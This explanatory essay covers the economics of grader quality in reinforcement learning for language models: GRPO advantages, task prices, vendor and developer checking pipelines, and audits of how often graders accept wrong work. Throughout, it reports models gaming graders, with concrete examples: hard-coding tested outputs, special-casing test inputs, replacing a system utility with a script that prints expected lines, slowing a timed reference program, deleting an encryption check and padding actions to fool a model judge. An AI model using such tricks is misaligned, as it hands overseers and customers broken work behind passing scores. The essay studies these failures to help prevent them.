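# The economics of verifier quality in commercial reinforcement learning

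## How graders produce the training signal, and who is involved

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, or "verifier" in most research papers, is a program, a test suite or a second model. Companies that develop large language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, mainly to improve the models at mathematics, programming and office work that takes many steps.

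The model learns whatever the grader rewards. If a grader accepts shoddy work, training makes shoddy work more common, and preventing this takes time and money. How much a company should spend on prevention, and who loses when it spends too little, depend on how the training works and on who buys what from whom.

In the industry, a "task" usually means a prompt together with its grader, and an "environment" means the software setting in which the model works. Barber and Denain describe this vocabulary in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, after interviewing 18 people at task-building startups and AI developers. For example, an environment could be an imitation of Airbnb's website. One task in it could have the prompt "Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in this city for these dates", with a grader that checks the model's final answer. In programming, the environment is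 typically a code repository frozen at some point in its history, and the grader runs tests on it. Most mathematics problems need no environment.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt. The model attempts it several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader scores every rollout, often with just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training software then changes the model's weights slightly, making attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely and attempts like those that scored below it less likely.

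*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced this scheme as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with 64 attempts sampled per question. Variants of it are in commercial use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one, which the company used to train an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or over 40 a second. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, so people can have read only a small fraction of them.

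The number that steers the update is the advantage. For attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group of attempts at the same prompt. An attempt's worth is thus purely relative to its neighbours, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also stresses. Side terms such as a penalty for length aside, how the attempt earned its reward does not enter the formula.

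In a hypothetical example, a program that reads prices from invoices stops at the first comma, so it reads "1,200.50" as 1. A bug report quotes that price and asks for a fix. The grader runs the program on "1,200.50" and checks that the result is 1200.5. Of eight attempts, two fix the bug properly by making the program ignore commas. One only adds a line that returns 1200.5 when the text is exactly "1,200.50", so the program still reads "3,400.00" as 3. The other five fail the check.

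Three attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

| Attempts | Number | Advantage with this grader | Advantage if the grader rejected the special case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper repair | 2 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Special case for the tested price | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Failed repair | 5 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces all three passing attempts equally. One more test, on "3,400.00", would have made the update discourage the special case and reinforce the proper repairs more strongly. Reflection AI names hard-coded outputs like this as a risk in its own training, so for programming tasks it had a language model examine the patches that passed their tests. When the model flagged a patch as a cheat, the patch's correctness score dropped to zero, which corresponds to moving from the third column of the table to the fourth.

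The formula gives a passing attempt a larger advantage when passes are rarer. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65; if only one in 64 passes, it is 7.9. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that models rarely pass, though still with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, because a group in which all attempts pass or all fail provides no training signal. But if no attempt solves a task properly and one passes by cheating, the task has the same pass rate as a hard, well-made one, and the cheating attempt receives the same large advantage.

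### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

The special case in the example is a false positive, because the grader rewarded wrong work. A false negative occurs when the grader rejects correct work. That would have happened in the example if the tests had also called a helper function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, and a correct repair had used a different name. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts (one of six here), and the false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects (zero of two).

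Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a grader's false positive, earning the reward without doing what the task's designer intended. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how the behaviour spreads across prompts, defines it in much the same way. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the trained reward has to rise while the true objective falls. A model that learns special-casing while its proper repairs also improve is therefore reward hacking only under the wider definition. That definition seems better for studying costs, because a buyer who receives a special-cased repair loses by it whatever happened to the model's average performance.

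Some false positives never lead to hacking. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur when a grader occasionally malfunctions and awards a point by accident. The attempt doesn't cause these errors, so the model has nothing to learn from them. Systematic errors depend on what the attempt contains. To study them, the researchers gave models arithmetic problems and built graders that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, whether or not the answer was correct.

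A model can learn to exploit a grader's systematic false positive only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Exploitability therefore depends on both the grader and the model. A loophole that a weak model never finds may be exploited by its successor, even if the grader hasn't changed, so a seller who checks a task once can't assume it will stay reliable for years of sales.

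None of this is visible in the reward. In the invoice example, the training log records a pass rate of 37.5 percent, although only 25 percent of the attempts repaired the bug, and the recorded rate rises if special-casing spreads. Detecting the gap requires the true score of each attempt, which is mostly unavailable outside constructed experiments because a company that could compute it cheaply would already be using it as the grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by training a small model on tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. A deliberately damaged grader supplies the reward, while the exact grader separately scores every rollout. The paper acknowledges that this limits the generality of its results, since few commercial tasks have such rules.

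### Three kinds of grader

Answer checkers compare the model's final answer with a stored correct one. They are cheap and fast, and they seldom reward a wrong answer. Their weakness is correct answers in an unexpected form: a checker that compares characters will reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Reflection AI started from a public library for checking mathematics and had to extend it, among other things, to recognise a square root typed as "sqrt(13)". (The same library also accepted some wrong answers, so the lean towards rejection is only a tendency.)

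Tests that run code are the usual grader for programming. They check what a program does, so a correct solution can pass however it is written. But they check only the inputs that the test's author thought of, which is the gap in the invoice example.

A model judge is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. It can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a summary or a piece of advice, but it also reacts to features unrelated to quality. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes reinforcement learning experiments in which an agent learned to insert strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, and the judge accepted them. The researchers stopped this by adding a separate check on style.

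These tendencies are loose. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader errs by accepting or by rejecting depends more on exactly what it checks and who built it than on its kind. Large developers also combine different kinds of grader. Reflection AI, for example, used an answer checker for mathematics, a model judge for most other science questions, and tests followed by a model judge for software.

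### Who pays and who can observe

A grader's mistakes reach the people who rely on a model's work in one of two ways. An AI developer trains a general model on tasks it has built or bought and sells access to the model, or a business uses a fine-tuning service to train an existing model further for its own purposes.

Task vendors are companies that build tasks and environments for AI developers. Some are specialised startups, while others, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data. The grader is part of the product. Surge AI, for instance, describes a collection of office tasks in 27 categories, each task with a Python program that scores the final state of the files and applications. A vendor pays for quality control and for the experts and engineers who write the tasks. It can test a task before delivery but often knows little about what happens to it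 afterwards. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or for collecting model solutions, the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer".

The AI developer pays for the tasks and for the computing power to train on them. It can observe more than anyone else in the chain because it has access to the rollouts, the scores, and the model before and after training. Reflection AI used that position to filter a pool of several million tasks, some from vendors, down to nearly one million, to remove tasks when it noticed new hacks during training, and to work with its vendors on the faults it found. But it still relied on model judges, which are also graders, to identify which passing solutions were sound.

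A fine-tuning service pays for the machines and the training software and recovers the cost in fees. It runs the rollouts and collects the scores, but the customer's grader is its only information about what the customer wants. In OpenAI's service, the customer defines the grader, as described in the guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. OpenAI is winding down the service and no longer admits new users. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email that gives January 6, 2027 as the end date for new training jobs. Microsoft (2026) and Amazon Web Services offer similar services.

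The business customer pays for both the training run and the grading. Under OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay for training time, including the time graders take, and separately for the text that a model judge processes. Under Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a job pauses when training and grading charges together reach $5,000. A more thorough grader therefore tends to increase the customer's bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* lists charts of reward scores, loss curves (a measure of how training is progressing) and accuracy, and the customer can try out the finished model. Microsoft also advises customers to inspect outputs during training, and to suspect reward hacking when scores improve while the visible quality gets worse. This advice is sound, but it relies on customers to detect reward hacking, and they may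 have the least experience doing so.

End users or their employers pay a subscription or usage fee. The users see finished work, such as an answer, a patch or a filled-in spreadsheet, but not the tasks or graders used to train the model. Outsiders, who never use the model but depend on something made with it, don't pay and usually notice nothing until something breaks.

Suppose the invoice task goes through this chain with its single test, although the vendor could have added the second in a few minutes before the sale. The developer trains on the task and thousands like it, and sees the pass rate rise. Months later, an accounting firm asks the model to repair its own software. The patch passes the firm's only test, and a supplier that billed 3,400 receives 3. The vendor or the developer would have paid for the extra checking before training began, but the loss falls much later on a firm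 that never saw the task and a supplier that has dealt with neither company. Whether these companies have reason to check enough depends on how large such losses are and how much of them prices, contracts or reputation pass back to whoever could have written the second test.

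## What it costs to build and check a grader

Writing the missing test for the invoice task takes a few minutes, but someone first has to notice that it is missing. Vendors sell the prompt, the grader and whatever checking they have done as one product, so most public prices are for whole tasks.

### What buyers pay

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

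Environments cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, these prices add between $100 and $1,500 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites and that developers reuse such purchases for later models. However, a researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful.

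These figures are what people in the trade remember or have heard, and they depend on the terms of sale, since exclusive rights cost several times more. Other public figures are not much better. The Information reports that the smaller contracts between AI developers and data startups run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. This fits the six- and seven-figure quarterly contracts that Barber and Denain heard about, but we can't calculate a price per task without knowing how many tasks the contracts cover. *The data industry is still immature*, a blog post, repeats a second-hand claim that Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than $1 million on a single environment.

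Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written when xAI's Grok 4 was a current model, argued that paying much less than $500 per task was already inefficient and that this figure would rise about fivefold within a year. Mechanize sells tasks, so it gains if buyers agree. It derived both numbers from the cost of computing power, and they describe what developers should pay rather than what anyone paid.

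None of these accounts separates the cost of building a grader from the cost of checking it, but Barber and Denain's interviewees suggest that checking takes a large share. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against reward hacking. Another found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and control the quality of their work. A third said that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

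### Tasks that machines build

Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At the prices above, buying that many from vendors would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million.

Kourabi and Patel use the public dataset SWE-rebench to describe how this kind of extraction works. The process starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and keeps those that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and software then runs the tests before and after the change. At least one test must fail before the change, every test that failed must pass after it, and no test that passed before may fail. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5 percent of the pull requests. The grader is almost free because the original programmers wrote the tests.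 But they wrote them to catch honest mistakes, and had no reason to expect a model that would try thousands of ways to pass.

Models can also write tasks from scratch cheaply. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports about $0.11 in model fees per verified task for a set of 32,112 tasks that involve operating a computer, or roughly $3,300 to $3,500 for the whole set. Such figures depend heavily on what they include. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about what others know, each candidate task cost $0.74 to generate, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because the filters rejected about twelve of every thirteen candidates. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports using about 4,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which model providers bill) per candidate task, but this covers only building the shared environments, not writing the tasks or deciding which to accept.

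Even $9.70 is about a twentieth of the lowest vendor price. The comparison somewhat understates what the pipeline costs, because model fees exclude the salaries of the people who designed it. The bigger uncertainty is whether a task that passed a pipeline's own filters is as sound as one that an expert wrote and a colleague checked. Reflection AI's experience suggests that such filters miss many flaws.

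### How Reflection AI checked its tasks

Reflection AI gives the most detailed public account of how a company checks tasks before commercial training. It reduced several million candidates to nearly one million tasks. It describes vendors' tasks as difficult and high-quality "but expensive", without giving a price. At $200 each, a million tasks would cost $200 million. The company therefore relied on its own pipelines for many of the tasks, and on filtering to make them usable.

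The checks differed by type of work, and the cheapest were mechanical. For terminal tasks, in which the model works by typing commands, a script containing the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. The reference script exposes a grader that rejects correct work, and the do-nothing script exposes one that rewards no work. Repeating the runs exposes a grader that gives different verdicts on the same work. Similarly, for software tasks, the grader had to fail the original code and pass the code with the reference change.

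The invoice task from the previous section would pass all of these checks. The reference repair always scores 1 and the untouched program always scores 0, yet the grader still accepts a line that handles only "1,200.50". Finding that fault requires a person or a model to consider wrong solutions.

Reflection AI used models for this, in two stages. In the first stage, the models only read the software tasks. After an initial review, they checked each task more strictly for three things: whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the visible material, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Each check used three separate model calls, and a single valid objection was enough to reject the task. This rule can reject many sound tasks. If each of the nine calls wrongly objected 5 percent of the time, independently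 of the others, the review would discard 37 percent of them ($1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$). A company with millions of candidate tasks can tolerate that loss, but a vendor that has paid an expert for each task can't afford it.

In the second stage, agents ran code. One agent looked for tests that were too narrow. When practical, it wrote a reasonable alternative solution and checked whether the grader rejected it. Another agent looked for tests that were too loose. It listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, matched each requirement to a test, and then tried to write incomplete programs that would still pass. On the invoice task, this agent would have had a good chance of finding the special case. For terminal tasks, Reflection AI gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known hacks and told it to earn full reward with a wrong or insufficient solution. The company discarded every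 task this agent hacked. It also discarded tasks that a strong model never solved in a set number of attempts, accepting that some of these were probably valid but hard.

The stored answer is often the least reliable part of a grader for mathematics and science questions, so Reflection AI had several models solve each question independently and kept it only if the models agreed. It also dropped questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since this suggests a wrong answer key.

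Office work was the hardest to check, because no test suite can decide whether a report is any good. A model wrote each synthetic task together with a rubric. The task then had to clear eight automatic checks and nine criteria that a model judge assessed, with up to ten rounds of revision. The writer and the judge came from the same model family, however, so Reflection AI asked a different family for a second opinion, with three votes on each of five kinds of defect. Only about 42 percent of the tasks survived. More than half of a set that had already passed 17 checks thus failed once a less closely related judge looked at it, and each survivor carried the production cost of about 2.4 tasks. (The 42 percent applies only to these synthetic office tasks.)

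Attacking agents then attempted the remaining tasks, some with access to the rubric and some without. One judge assessed whether each result met the rubric, and another assessed whether it achieved what the task's author wanted. When the judges disagreed, the rubric was probably exploitable.

Checking continued during training. The judge that examined passing patches used a list of known hacks, which staff extended as the model found new ones. Other judges examined groups of attempts that had all failed, to find out whether the task was difficult or broken, and near-identical patches that had received different grades.

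The account doesn't give the cost of any of these steps. The reduction from several million tasks to one million does show that each task used in training carried the cost of producing or buying several and rejecting the others. It doesn't measure how many tasks were defective, because Reflection AI also removed duplicates and tasks that were too easy.

### What the labour costs

The best public figure for human checking comes from a benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing finished models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI and the data company Scale AI revised 731 programming tasks. These have the same parts as training tasks: an instruction, a code repository, a reference solution and hidden tests.

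Models did the first search and flagged 200 tasks. One model compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution. Another reviewed failed attempts by four agent setups and classified each failure as the fault of the agent or the task. This second check found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults show only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

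Twenty-three contracted engineers then judged every flag and left 43 of the 200 tasks unchanged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution attempted the task from the new text. The new text went into the benchmark only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Over the whole revision, the team repaired 391 tasks and retired 89.

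The engineers spent 404 hours. The cost per task depends on which tasks those hours covered, and the paper is unclear about this. Its summary connects the hours to the 480 repaired or retired tasks, but its description of the method connects them to judging the 200 flagged ones. The paper gives no wage, so the last column of this table assumes $100 an hour.

| 404 hours divided among | Tasks | Time per task | Cost at an assumed $100 an hour |
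|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks | 200 | 2 hours | $202 |
| Repaired or retired tasks | 480 | 50 minutes | $84 |
| All tasks in the original set | 731 | 33 minutes | $55 |

By the middle estimate, checking and repairing a task by hand costs on average about 40 percent of the price of a $200 task and about 4 percent of the price of a $2,000 one. The work varied widely between tasks. Well over half of the repaired tasks needed changes only to grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary, while rewriting an instruction took two engineers. These figures exclude the model fees for running four agent setups on all 731 tasks.

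Most of this effort went into fixing faults that made the grader reject correct work. Weak tests, which allow reward hacking by letting incomplete work pass, accounted for only one repair and 33 of the retirements. Dan and colleagues retired those 33 tasks because the engineers didn't write new tests. We therefore can't infer much from the 404 hours about how long it takes to make a loose grader strict. A later audit still found hackable tasks in a sample of the cleaned set.

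### Why finding a fault is cheaper than fixing it

That later audit comes from Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, which measured what it costs to have models search for loose tests. In the main experiment, a model received a bug report, the tests and the beginning of the reference solution, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches, and for those that passed, a second model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan then compared the results with those of the reference solution. In the invoice example, such a program might try "3,400.00", which would expose the special case.

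The execution checks on 49 tasks, including three rounds of attacks and the comparisons, cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 29 cents per task, and took a few hours of computing. An audit of 384 rewarded rollouts from one of Nvidia's public training sets cost $2.51, or about two-thirds of a cent each. Similar searches of two other public training sets cost $45.88 and $26.75.

The comparison with the reference solution is essential. When Rajan withheld the reference from the attacking model, 31 percent of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. An auditor who skipped the comparison would have discarded tasks for accepting correct work.

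At these prices, cost is a poor reason for a vendor selling programming tasks for $200 or more not to search its graders for flaws. But the prices depend on having a reference solution and a program that can be run, and much office work has neither. Finding no flaws is also weak evidence that a grader is sound, since a stronger attacking model finds more.

Repairing a grader is harder than finding a flaw in it, which takes only one wrong patch that the tests accept. A repair takes a new test that rejects the wrong patch and still accepts the reference solution, and ideally every other correct solution. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, write such tests and then ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. Those that Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that required the opposite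 of the documented behaviour. Adding one of these tests to a grader would stop the hack but also make the grader reject the reference solution.

A model judge also could not reliably identify which repairs had worked. Rajan ran the repair process four times on a set that included eight hackable tasks, and compared the judge's verdicts with the results of running every test. In three of the runs, a "gate" first discarded tests that failed on the reference solution.

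| Repair run | Model fees | Repaired according to the judge | Confirmed by running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $5.57 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Gate, three judge votes | $3.60 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gate, different retry prompt | $4.39 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Gate, one judge vote | $2.13 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In the run without a gate, which gives the cleanest comparison, the judge reported seven repairs and execution confirmed one. In the other three runs, a file mix-up led the model to write tests against the wrong exploits, which probably lowered the confirmed counts. Fees were trivial in all four runs, but working repairs and trustworthy ways to recognise them were scarce.

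Gupta and Joshi's survey of October 2026 gives a much more optimistic estimate, saying that a repair process fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per repair. That estimate comes from the first version of Rajan's paper, and Rajan has since withdrawn the claim. Three of the eleven tasks had never been shown to be hackable, because the attacking model had passed them only with the correct fix, and the count of repairs relied on the judge's verdicts. The run produced only two confirmed repairs, at $1.80 each, and left six of the eight hackable tasks unrepaired.

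Rajan reports better results in the third version of the paper, from November 2026. The process starts from wrong patches that tests had rewarded in public training data, and it counts a repair only if the new test, when run, passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches. So models can now usually write a test against a known hack, provided that running the test confirms that it works. But each test is only guaranteed to stop the patch it was written for. If the vendor adds a check on "3,400.00" to the invoice task, a model can still pass by special-casing two prices instead of one.

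### Costs that recur with every rollout

A vendor or developer pays for an audit once per task. A stronger grader adds to the cost of every attempt the model makes at the task, and the total can grow large.

Developers can limit the cost of grading by calling an expensive grader only when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. Cheap answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so *TinyV* (2025) has a small language model review only the rejected answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also uses its second grader only on rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the review in *TinyV* added 6 percent to the time for each training step, the combined grader in *From Accuracy to Robustness* added 25.7 percent to training time, and each raised the trained model's accuracy by two to three points. This design can't catch false positives, because the second grader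 never sees accepted answers. To catch hacks, a developer has to review the passes instead, as Reflection AI did for software.

Extra grading time matters less when rollouts are slow to generate. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model annotated rollouts during training. A step took 512 seconds when the annotator ran on an outside provider's service and 506 seconds when a smaller one ran on a single local chip. Generating the rollouts took about three-quarters of that time. In an earlier set of runs, however, the provider's service was congested and a step took 1,259 seconds. Most of the extra time was spent waiting in a queue, and the training hardware costs money even while idle.

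Graders that look things up can be far more expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check answers by searching the web. At 32,768 answers per step, 300 steps and $35 per thousand searches, it would cost $344,064. The researchers' own method, which draws its reward from signals inside a language model, cost $3,818 in computing time for the same number of steps, about a ninetieth as much. The researchers had an interest in a favourable comparison, but their estimate for Gemini is, if anything, low, since it counts only one search per answer and excludes the fee for the model itself.

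At 3.5 cents per answer, grading the 100 million rollouts in Reflection AI's training run would have cost $3.5 million. The company limited its own grading costs by sending its reward-hacking judge only the software and terminal rollouts that had already passed their tests, and by giving it only the final patch instead of everything the model had done to produce it.

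## How often graders accept wrong work

How much a company should spend on checking graders depends on how many of them are faulty. Researchers have measured this mostly on public programming tasks, where anyone can run the tests.

In Rajan's audit, a task counts as hackable if a patch from the attacking model passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python programs that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of them, or 28.6 percent. On three of the 14, its only passing patches were the correct fix, in two cases line for line. (A short fix is often also the shortest way to pass.) That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent.

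Some of the 11 are blatant. One patch returned the word "memoryview", which the test expected, no matter what binary data it received. Another checked which function had called it and applied the fix only if one of two tests was running. Others are debatable, since a patch can differ from the reference on an obscure input and still be a reasonable fix. Only four of the 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference on a case the bug report mentions. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

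### Graders lose value as models improve

Rajan repeated the attack with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, and then again without showing it any of the reference solution.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

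The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The last row is closest to training, because a model in training doesn't see the reference solution. But all these attackers saw the tests, which a model in training usually doesn't. On the other hand, a model in training may make dozens of attempts at a task and receives a reward for each one that passes, while the attackers proposed at most three patches per run. Over three runs with the reference visible, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks at least once.

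The tests did not change between the first row and the second, so a task can lose value while it sits in a developer's collection. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse purchased environments for later models, which is worrying unless the developers also repeat the checks. This loss is hard to notice because the rising pass rate looks like learning.

Model judges can also become less reliable as the models they grade improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without a reference answer, rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one.

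Better models are also better at auditing, and repeating an audit like Rajan's for each new model is affordable, at about 30 cents per task in model fees. But a vendor that has already been paid has little direct reason to do so.

Graders can still accept wrong work after recent repairs. Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2 after 404 hours of engineers' time, but the engineers had mostly fixed graders that rejected correct work. Rajan then attacked 100 of the benchmark's tasks with Sonnet 5.5, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and the model hacked 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. On a further 35 tasks, a patch passed but the comparison didn't settle whether it was correct.

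### Terminal tasks, scientific results and side effects

Loose graders are common outside bug fixing too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent types commands. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) saw the task description and were told to look for shortcuts, but couldn't read the grader. They hacked 323 tasks, or 16 percent. A model judge decided which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the dataset that came out of this work, reports 331 hackable tasks among 1,860, after removing tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

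In one of these tasks, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the grader calls a standard program that lists them. An agent replaced that program with a script that prints the three expected lines. Such tampering is less common than code that passes the tests but contains no real logic, which appeared in 62 percent of the recorded hacks.

The 16 percent is probably low for these models, because agents that can read a grader find more ways to exploit it. KernelBench, another benchmark, rewards fast code. On one of its tasks, attackers that could read the grader found a way on two occasions to slow down the reference program their code was timed against. Attackers without that access never found it in 49 attempts.

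Some graders are much harder to hack. In Rajan's audit, Sonnet 5.5 hacked only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A longer attack on the science tasks, with an hour for each, succeeded on none of the 61 that finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in known ways and submitted them. Five of 40 graders accepted something clearly wrong, though none of the attacks had exploited these five. One of them checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it gave full reward when the locations of the optima were missing.

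A grader can also check the requested work properly but miss damage done along the way. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs on two benchmarks of everyday and office software, added one unwanted change to each and resubmitted them. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sent the last one twice also passed, because the tests match each request to a person without counting the requests. Duplicates like this passed in all six tasks built from two of the 16 templates Abrich examined. In WorkArena, where agents fill in forms, the grader passed all 36 runs that filled in an unrequested field when it ran only once, after submission. Running it after every entry caught many of these changes, but still missed an unrequested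 text field filled in last.

Both graders rejected every planted omission or wrong value that left the result incorrect. Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, so the results prove that the loopholes exist but not how common they are. Abrich also runs a company whose tools check whether automated actions had their intended effect. In AppWorld's published runs, agents repeated an identical payment request in 29 of the 249 runs that included a payment request, but all 29 runs failed, so none of these repeats earned an undeserved pass.

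### What models actually submit

Hackable tasks show what graders would accept from a model that tries to cheat. Most models in ordinary use haven't been told to cheat, and the share of their passing attempts that are wrong can be much smaller than the share of tasks that are hackable.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing runs by 2026 models on five programming benchmarks. For each run, an agent listed the requirements in the prompt, wrote tests for those it suspected the run had missed, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that demanded more than the prompt did. Of the runs, 34.4 percent failed at least one remaining test. Many of these failures were oversights rather than deliberate hacks, but the original grader still rewarded them. On SWE-bench Verified the failure rate was only 7.6 percent, although Sonnet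 5.5 could hack more than half of the tasks Rajan sampled from that benchmark.

The two studies disagree sharply about DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests. Yao and colleagues found that 43.5 percent of passing runs were wrong. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from its leaderboard and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. Differences in the runs and models seem unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold gap. The researchers seem to have found similar amounts of deviation but judged very differently how much of it matters. About 40 percent of the patches Rajan checked behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions state. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 patches were wrong, but a stricter review confirmed only 12 of these, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 0.9 percent as a lower bound. The higher figure also depends on method. When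 Yao and colleagues reused tests from one run on others to save money, they rejected far more runs, and the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections.

The measurements most relevant to the economics of training are of data that has already been used to train a model. The SWE-smith team fine-tuned a model on 5,016 attempts selected because their patches passed the tests. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests determined what it learned from in much the same way. Rajan compared a sample of these patches with the reference fixes, and did the same for two other public datasets.

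| Training data | Passing patches checked | Differed on a case in the bug report | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces (October 2026) | 384 | not given | 2.3% |

One of the wrong patches recognised the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed the encryption check from a login service. Models made all the final judgments, and the SWE-smith figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on the reviewer. The lower rate for Nvidia's data may partly reflect a stricter review. That rate would be 4.4 percent if every case that only one reviewer called wrong were in fact wrong.

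A fourth public training set, SWE-Gym, looks much worse. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt tasks from the set and collected 1,854 different patches that passed. They classed 26.1 percent as wrong. For each of these, two models had judged the patch incorrect, and a script showed that it broke something that worked both before the change and with the reference fix. Rajan would have ignored many such breaks because the bug reports don't mention them. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches classed as wrong without seeing the verdicts. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the rate may be somewhat too high. But the method also misses incomplete fixes that break nothing.

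The rate at which graders accept wrong work ranges from 2 to 26 percent, depending on the tasks, the model that attempted them, and above all whether "wrong" means failing the request or damaging anything at all. Customers would probably prefer the second definition because it counts work that breaks their software.

### Graders that reject correct work

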